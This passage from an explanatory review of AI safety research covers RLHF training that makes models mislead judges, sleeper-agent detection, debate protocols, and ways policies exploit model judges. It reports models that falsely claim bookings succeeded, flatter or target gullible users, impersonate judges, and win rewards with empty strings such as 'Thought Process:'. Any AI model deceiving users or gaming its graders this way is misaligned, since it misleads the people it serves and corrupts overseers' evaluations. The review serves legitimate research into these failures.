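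The researchers then tried to detect misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Others had used this method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The method scored 99.3 per cent on the sleeper agent, on a measure where guessing scores 50, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward.

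Wen and colleagues conclude that a detector's success on induced deception may not carry over to unintended deception. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the probe detects an internal state that accompanies sabotage in a sleeper agent. Selection for approval doesn't require such a state. A policy can learn to write convincing errors without representing them internally as errors, which would leave the probe nothing to detect.

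### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it. Using the original code, they reproduced the simulated part of the result for the general reward, in which the training reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A for some models and B for others. Even the starting model that the original team released chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions.

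The cause was in the code, which cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission or mention the shortening.

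A policy in this position can guess correctly about half the time, but it can't learn to do much better. The reward model can't penalize an invented quotation either, because it has no story to check it against. The main way left to get a higher reward is to argue more persuasively. The policy is similar to the one in the three-output example that could never produce a correct answer, whose approval rose only because convincing errors replaced plain ones.

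Chandna and colleagues reran training for the general reward with three changes:

- The policy and the reward model both saw the full story.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama-2-7B.
- The policy reasoned before choosing an option, and the reward model received new instructions for judging the argument and its quotations.

Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

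They then removed the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking, in which reward rose as accuracy fell, did not return. This result contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed to its disappearance, and no further run separates their effects.

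They also use a stricter test for reward hacking, counting it only when accuracy falls, whereas in the original finding by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while correctness stayed roughly level. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still have learned to argue more convincingly, and only a test with human readers could show whether it had.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun training with the task-specific reward. They point out that the task-specific reward model had the same handicap in a worse form, because it had not seen the stories during its own training either. Each corrected run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, which limited how many they could do.

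The critics examined the programming task only briefly. Its code cut off roughly 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Penalising programs that exceed the limit could train a model to write compactly, which could explain some of the loss of readability. But the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect on programs.

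They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and consider the risk plausible for future models. But they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid annotators' ratings in the usual way.

### The reply, and what survives

The original researchers replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision. They had not prompted the policies to deceive anyone, trained them on deceptive examples or rewarded deception explicitly. In their view, an exploitable reward does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional, since by that standard almost any training on human preferences would count as intentional. They called the missing story realistic, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. They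 added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that only the best-funded companies can easily afford to train on long texts.

The argument about limited time has some force, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, more than an ordinary reader can get through in three minutes. But a person who doubts a quotation can look for it in the passage, while the reward model never could. The judges in the earlier study that supplied the human judgments also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues note that these judges had other help, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations. Limited time also doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy, because that simulates a writer who hasn't read the story rather than a rater in a hurry.

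The human results on the reading questions are still valid as measurements, but their explanation has changed. People accepted 70.2 per cent of the wrong answers after the model was trained with the general reward, up from 46.7 per cent. This shows that people become easier to fool when training rewards arguments without access to the evidence, but not whether the same thing happens when the policy and the reward model can both read the text. The task-specific result needs the same qualification, although nobody has tested a corrected version of it.

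The corrected run does not establish the opposite either. Its policy still got 28 per cent of questions wrong, and no one measured how convincing those errors were. As in the three-output example, correctness and the false-positive rate can rise together. An increase in accuracy therefore rules out the claim that training made the model more persuasive but no more correct, but the remaining errors may still have become harder for people to catch.

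The programming result holds up best. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward was based on actually running the programs. Training on all the tests produced much smaller side effects than training on two. If both runs used the same token limits, as seems likely, those limits cannot explain the difference. But the evidence comes from ten students and one small model, and the reward used two simple tests in place of human ratings. Such a reward may not count as a judge.

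### Raters who see only part of the evidence

Raters judge less well when they lack time or access to information, but giving them more time helps only with the first problem. Suppose an assistant books flights through a tool that the customer cannot see and that fails 30 per cent of the time. The customer rates each message by how likely a successful booking seems from it. A trusting customer gives 1 to a report of success and 0 to an admission of failure, so when the tool fails, the assistant can still earn the full reward by falsely reporting success.

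Experience with the assistant does not remove its incentive to lie. Suppose the customer learns that the assistant always reports success, whether or not the booking went through. The customer now rates the report 0.7, because that is how often it is true, but still rates an honest admission of failure 0. Even a customer who knows exactly how often the assistant lies will keep rewarding the lie, unless the rating depends on honesty as well as the expected outcome. Access to the tool's record would help, but studying the message for longer doesn't, since a false report reads just like a true one.

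The missing stories created a similar problem. A reward model that has never seen the text may be unable to distinguish an invented quotation from a genuine one, so it gives both the same reward. The original experiment is informative about cases where the judge can't see the source material. These may be common in practice, for instance when a rater sees an agent's final report but not the files it changed.

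### Feedback from users

Unlike paid annotators, users judge answers to their own questions, often ones in which they have a personal stake, and developers can collect their reactions for free through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Chandna and colleagues treat training on this feedback as a separate case with stronger evidence behind it, and say that it has already misled people in production systems.

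In the best-known incident, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites OpenAI's rollbacks as a sign that optimizing for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests. However, the incident was not a controlled experiment, and a flattering model doesn't necessarily make its users believe anything false.

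An answer pleases people if they like it, persuades them if it changes what they believe or decide, and misleads them if it leaves them believing something false. These effects need separate evidence. For example, a correct proof can persuade people without misleading them, and a false claim that a booking succeeded can both please and mislead them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) mainly measures how much models please users. Across 11 models, the researchers found that the models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. A model can also please a user by disagreeing with them, for example when they write that they think they did something wrong. The affirming answers led people to trust the models more, which could make people more likely to accept later errors.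 But the study compares models with people, not the same model before and after training, so it cannot show that training on approval caused the difference.

Training a model to be warm, a quality people like, can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), researchers tuned models for warmth and then asked them factual questions. This raised the error rate by an estimated 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief. The models were trained for warmth, not approval, so the result bears on only part of the question.

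### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, the model talked to users, who rated the conversations, and was then trained on the best- and worst-rated ones. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly exposing real people to a possibly manipulative model would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

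The four test settings cover all three effects. In the therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. On political questions, it learned to agree with users' opinions, however extreme. Both behaviors please users without requiring them to believe anything false about the model's answer.

In the advice setting, users had not yet decided whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to persuade them by leaving out the drawbacks, which made the harmful choice more likely. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim success, which misled users who could not see the tool. Sometimes it talked them out of the trip instead, or carried on as if nothing had happened.

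These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers also found them in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviours are probably not a quirk of one small model.

In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement would win their approval. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

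Paid annotation offers some protection against such targeting. The policy usually has no information about the annotator who will rate an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves during a conversation, and training can make a behaviour depend on those clues. The protection disappears when annotators converse with the model themselves.

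Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, models trained with a user population that was 2 per cent gameable scored no differently from the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training data made detection harder, because it improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data.

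Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter missed. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

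Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. In it, users who make the harmful choice always have a good experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The 2 per cent result partly answers this objection, since it requires only a small minority of such users, but researchers would still have to show that this minority exists and that a model can identify its members from the conversation.

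Williams and colleagues, who studied simulated users, relied on Wen and colleagues for evidence from real people. They regarded those results as a conservative estimate of what training on user feedback could do. Micah Carroll, a joint first author of the Williams study, later co-wrote the critique of that evidence. The programming result still gives the Williams argument some support, but the reading results now give it much less.

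## Outputs that are harder to check

Wen and colleagues found that training made programs less modular, harder to read, and more likely to be approved when they were wrong. A judge can misjudge such a program even if its tone and presentation have no influence, because checking it takes more time or skill than the judge has.

Checkability is how reliably a given judge, with given time and tools, can tell whether an output is correct. It differs from correctness, which depends only on the output and the task. It also differs from readability, which is how easily the judge can follow the steps, and from persuasiveness, which is how likely the judge is to accept the output whether or not it is correct.

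If a correct proof fills sixty dense pages, a mathematician with one hour can neither confirm it nor find a fault, so it is barely checkable for her. If someone rewrites it in Lean, the proof is no easier to read, but Lean can check the steps, and she only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

A wrong proof can be easy to read. Suppose a = b, so that a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), and dividing by a − b gives a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. A reader who notices that a − b is zero finds the mistake in seconds, but a pupil who doesn't know that division by zero is forbidden can follow every line and find nothing wrong.

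Readable code can also contain a bug that appears only in rare cases. A one-line program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. It fails on 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The bug affects 3 years in every 400, so a judge who tries ten years at random has about a 7 per cent chance of finding it, but a judge who knows the century rule sees the omission at once.

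Checkability can't be measured on correct outputs alone, because a judge that accepts everything gets all of those right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, therefore define it by two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the policy's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the judge rejects every wrong solution that any policy of the same type could write.

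Neither people nor neural networks meet these conditions perfectly, so in practice Kirchner and colleagues look for a high acceptance rate on correct solutions and a low false-positive rate under a limited search for convincing errors. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that the completeness condition mixes checkability with correctness. A policy may get some problems wrong and still write solutions that a judge can check, so they require only that the judge accept correct solutions.

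### How training produces them

One route is selection for approval, which removes the errors that a judge notices and leaves the subtler ones.

Outputs can also become harder to check when the scorer makes no mistakes. If only the final answer is scored against an answer key, a policy gains nothing by explaining it clearly. Training will reinforce any habit that slightly improves accuracy, even if it makes the solution unreadable.

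Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI observed this when they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, reliably distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones for the starting model, but became slower and less accurate when judging the trained model. The decline was largest on questions the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch errors.

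Replacing a fallible judge with an exact checker therefore closes the first route but leaves the second open.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve clarity by adding a small judge, which they call the verifier, to the reward. In their main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the pretraining compute of the policy, which they call the prover. Each round of training has four steps:

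1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a balanced mixture from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a problem and a randomly assigned role. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role a wrong one that does so.
3. The training program compares the verifier's score for each solution with the average for its group. A solution that scores above average earns the excess if its correctness fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. All other solutions lose 1.
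4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

For example, a correct solution that scores 2 points above average earns +2 in the helpful role and −2 in the sneaky role. The helpful prover is therefore rewarded for solutions that are both correct and easy for a weaker model to verify, while the sneaky prover produces errors that the next verifier can learn from.

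Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

In the main human study, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments of solutions by the helpful prover and the comparison models. Half of the solutions were correct. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the starting model's, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems.

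The gain in clarity came with a loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness.

The human evidence is much weaker on soundness. Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed, which suggests that errors designed to fool a small model also fool people in a hurry. But this was a pilot study with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, the game produces one policy whose work people can check and another whose errors are harder to catch. The method also requires known answers throughout training, and most tasks that need a judge don't have them.

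Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then a translator to rewrite its solutions, without changing the answers, so that a small verifier could check them. On grade-school mathematics, the solver was 57.0 per cent accurate and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, while a prover trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3 per cent. Part of that gap may arise because this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

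Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Separating the solver from the translator also creates a new problem, because the translator has to defend the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. The translator then has the same task as a sneaky prover, and the judge's soundness is the only protection.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In both games, the judge sees a single solution. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate is meant to expose errors that the judge would not find alone.

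*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a software library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed. Narrowing the dispute is essential because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, even if the AI's reasoning is short, a version that a person could check in full may be too long to write out.

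Debate works only if the honest debater can find the error in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

For example, suppose N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and a dishonest debater claims that N is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that N is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, so the honest debater has to guess which range to challenge.

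The honest debater has a one in ten chance of guessing the right range. If it challenges any other range, the claim under dispute is true and the dishonest debater wins. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and after three rounds the honest debater has only a one in a thousand chance of having guessed right every time. Reaching a single number that the judge could test by division would take about 300 rounds.

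Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and give little weight to a failure to find one. They were more worried by debates on physics problems, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims of this sort are all true is about one in a thousand. At least one is almost certainly false, but questioning the debater can't reveal which, because the debater doesn't know either.

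A judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments are often long too. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99 per cent certain, the chance that they all hold is 37 per cent. Every step the judge inspects in an honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in a dishonest one. Accepting arguments until someone finds a flaw rewards obfuscation, while rejecting them on suspicion penalizes correct answers with complicated justifications.

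### Estimating probabilities instead of finding flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the honest debater's task. In their protocol, a prover called Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims, and an estimator called Bob only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

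In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90 per cent probability while maintaining that exactly one is false, so Alice's conclusion certainly fails. Suppose the debate lasts one round and Alice challenges a random estimate as too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her expected gain is 0.09 − 0.09, or zero, so Bob can defend himself without knowing where the factor is.

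Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot profitably challenge, without needing vastly more computation than she does. But the bound on his computation contains the term 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice splits an argument into at each level. This term is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so the theory suits arguments with many levels and few branches.

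The protocol also needs an honest Alice to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ measures the argument's fragility. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100.

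Fragility also reduces the payoff the theory guarantees an honest Alice, which is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels below the original question. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one in a hundred million when ρ is 100. The training signal for honesty could therefore become too weak to detect amid random variation in rewards.

If Alice has only fragile arguments for a correct answer, she loses, just as she would with an obfuscated argument for a wrong one. The protocol therefore stops rewarding obfuscated arguments without making them checkable, and it also rejects some correct arguments. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and fixed.

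Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train language models in this game, using long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They report in *When Debate Fails* that the incentives went wrong, contrary to the theory's predictions, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to its assumptions.

### Training with a critic

Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in a judge's accuracy from training the debaters. Two years later, Google DeepMind ran the closest test of whether a critic protects a judge during training.

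In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

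The baseline policy soon learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained them when training was 30 per cent complete. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's own analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the link between the judge's verdicts and correctness stayed near its initial strength for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

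Peak accuracy was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. A policy trained on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen by default in debate training, and prevented it with limits of up to 150 words. Such limits may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Even with a limit, the critic learned to object almost every time, including when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

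The problem was worse with a judge that had to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with no reply.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no such benefit from replies on programming and logic tasks, where a single critique accounted for almost all of the improvement. They did not train their models to win, which may be why their critics made fewer false accusations for the proposers to answer.

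In three of their five pairings of debaters and judges, adding a critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with a one-sided defence of the answer, and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The critics there were no better than the judges at recognizing wrong answers, and the judges checked the work less after hearing a critic, often summarizing the disagreement instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, adds mathematics and again finds that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough.

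People seem to gain from debate in some cases where models don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant.

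The human result is modest. The researchers designed the questions so that about half the participants would start with a false belief about the subject. Random guessing after the debate would have raised accuracy to 50 per cent, a rise equal to about half of the observed gain. The debaters were also untrained, so the experiment doesn't show how people would fare against a model trained to win their votes.

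### Reviewers and plausible but wrong patches

Software teams already use AI critics to review code written by other AI systems. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches (proposed code changes) for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests or a closer comparison with the official fix. The benchmark had already filtered out the easiest errors to detect, much as a judge does during training.

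The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much it thinks and how many tools it uses.

| Wrong patches accepted, per cent | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67 | 47 | 45 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65 | 60 | 49 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78 | 64 | 51 |

With more effort, reviewers judged the same patches more accurately, but at every setting they still accepted at least 45 per cent of the wrong ones. They rejected a much smaller share of the correct patches, between 6 and 20 per cent. If one patch in six is wrong before review, 83 per cent are correct, compared with 91 per cent of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort.

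Some of these accepted errors may not be errors, because the original problem reports for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the other 23, or 35 per cent. However, a language model was used to identify which requirements the reports contained, and no person has confirmed its output.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the relevant fault in their comments. A critic pointing out the fault would have told these reviewers nothing new, because they had already found it and still had to decide whether it made the patch wrong.

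## Surface features that model judges reward

A surface feature is a property of an output, such as length, tone or formatting, that can change a judge's verdict without making the output more correct. Surface features can lead a judge to reach the wrong verdict even when the output is easy to check.

Thorough answers tend to be long and well organized, so a judge that favours length and organization will often be right about ordinary outputs. Training against the judge weakens this connection, because a policy can add words and headings without adding substance. Other surface features, such as a stock closing phrase, have little to do with quality even before training. In the extreme case, some judges mark a string such as a lone colon as correct, even though it contains no answer.

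By 2023, researchers had documented that model judges prefer long answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone among the failures that developers have since reported from training on rubrics. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept overlong wrong answers to factual questions, which would mislead the model being trained.

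Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that when judges rate code, they give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. One judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and its ratings differed from the reference ratings by an average of 0.96 points. It gave too many 4s and 5s, which made it less accurate than rating every codebase a 3, which would have had an average error of 0.92 points.

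### Empty answers that judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding degenerate strings when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and a reference answer, and only had to check whether the response's final answer matched the reference.

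During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers then gave it 5,000 new questions, 94 per cent of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the others were versions of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 per cent of these responses correct. A KL penalty with β set at 0.01 did not prevent the collapse.

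Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten such strings: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English phrases that typically open a solution, and the word "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They paired each string with questions from five collections. None of the strings contains an answer, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one.

| Judge | Average acceptance, per cent | Highest acceptance, per cent | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
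|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | not measured |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | not measured |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scores almost as high as GPT-4o, yet it accepts two thirds of the empty responses. An accuracy test on ordinary answers misses this flaw because those answers are rarely empty. Training can still reinforce empty responses, even if the policy produces them only occasionally.

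One possible explanation is that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the response. Zhao and colleagues saw Claude 4 do this occasionally. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on grade-school mathematics, and from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on competition mathematics. On one set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so the explanation is incomplete.

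Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on the combined set accepted 0.1 per cent of the test strings and agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which alone reduced acceptance from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent. The opening sentences helped mainly with the worst case, where acceptance fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

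Not all newer judges share this weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 strings on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 per cent of the problems and "True" on 0.4 per cent, and always rejected the other twelve. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in the same year, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7 per cent.

### Scores that rise while accuracy falls

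A policy can also keep writing full solutions but learn to add surface features that confuse the judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observed this on grade-school mathematics in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the problem, the true answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5.

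The policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The policy had begun to fill its solutions with brackets and invented HTML tags. Missing evidence could explain the errors of reward models that scored arguments about stories they had not seen, but it can't explain this judge's mistake, because the judge had the correct answer.

The researchers also trained the same policies with a rule-based checker that compared answers with the key:

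| Accuracy after training, per cent | 0.5B policy, checker | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, checker | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

The larger policy lost nearly all its ability when trained on the judge without a penalty, although this result comes from a single run. Training also gave up to 2.5 points for putting the reasoning and answer inside prescribed tags, compared with at most 2 for correctness, which may have led the policy to experiment with tags. The runs with the checker used the same formatting reward and didn't collapse, so the judge must have been essential to the failure.

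Gradient regularization, the method in the last row, rests on the idea that quality usually changes gradually as an answer's meaning changes. If a few extra brackets raise a score from 1 to 5, the judge is probably wrong. Ackermann and colleagues therefore steer the policy away from places where small changes to its parameters would change the reward sharply:

objective = expected reward − γ × (norm of the reward's gradient)²

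The gradient's norm measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters, and γ sets how heavily training penalizes that steepness. At each step, the training program computes the ordinary gradient, moves the parameters very slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update, so that the policy moves towards parameters where the reward changes less steeply.

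The method beat the KL penalty in all four columns, though the researchers had not tuned the strength of either for these tasks. In the run without a penalty, the gradient norm rose just as the policy began to exploit the judge, which fits the theory.

But the theory assumes that outputs vary continuously, and text does not. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could favour a region where the judge is wrong but the reward is flat. Persuasive errors may well create such regions, because if a wrong argument convinces a judge, many rewordings of it probably will too. A small change to the policy would then hardly affect the reward, so the penalty would offer little protection.

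### Planting a preference in the judge

A real judge may have several preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited or when it started. Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to control both the preference and its strength. One judge scores the output against a rubric, and a second detects a single planted feature:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

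The reference score is the rubric score alone, which has some bias because it also comes from a model judge, Qwen3.5-27B. Two of the researchers rescored a sample of outputs by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained either on instruction-following tasks or on medical questions. For each task, Wang and colleagues planted four preferences in separate runs:

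- **Words:** a particular word or phrase, such as "empower" in the instruction tasks or "feel free" at the end of medical answers.
- **Tone:** blessings and similar friendly closings.
- **Format:** an answer built in exactly three parts.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.

They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which both the training reward had pulled clearly ahead of the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

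| Task and planted preference | Onset, training step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical, words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
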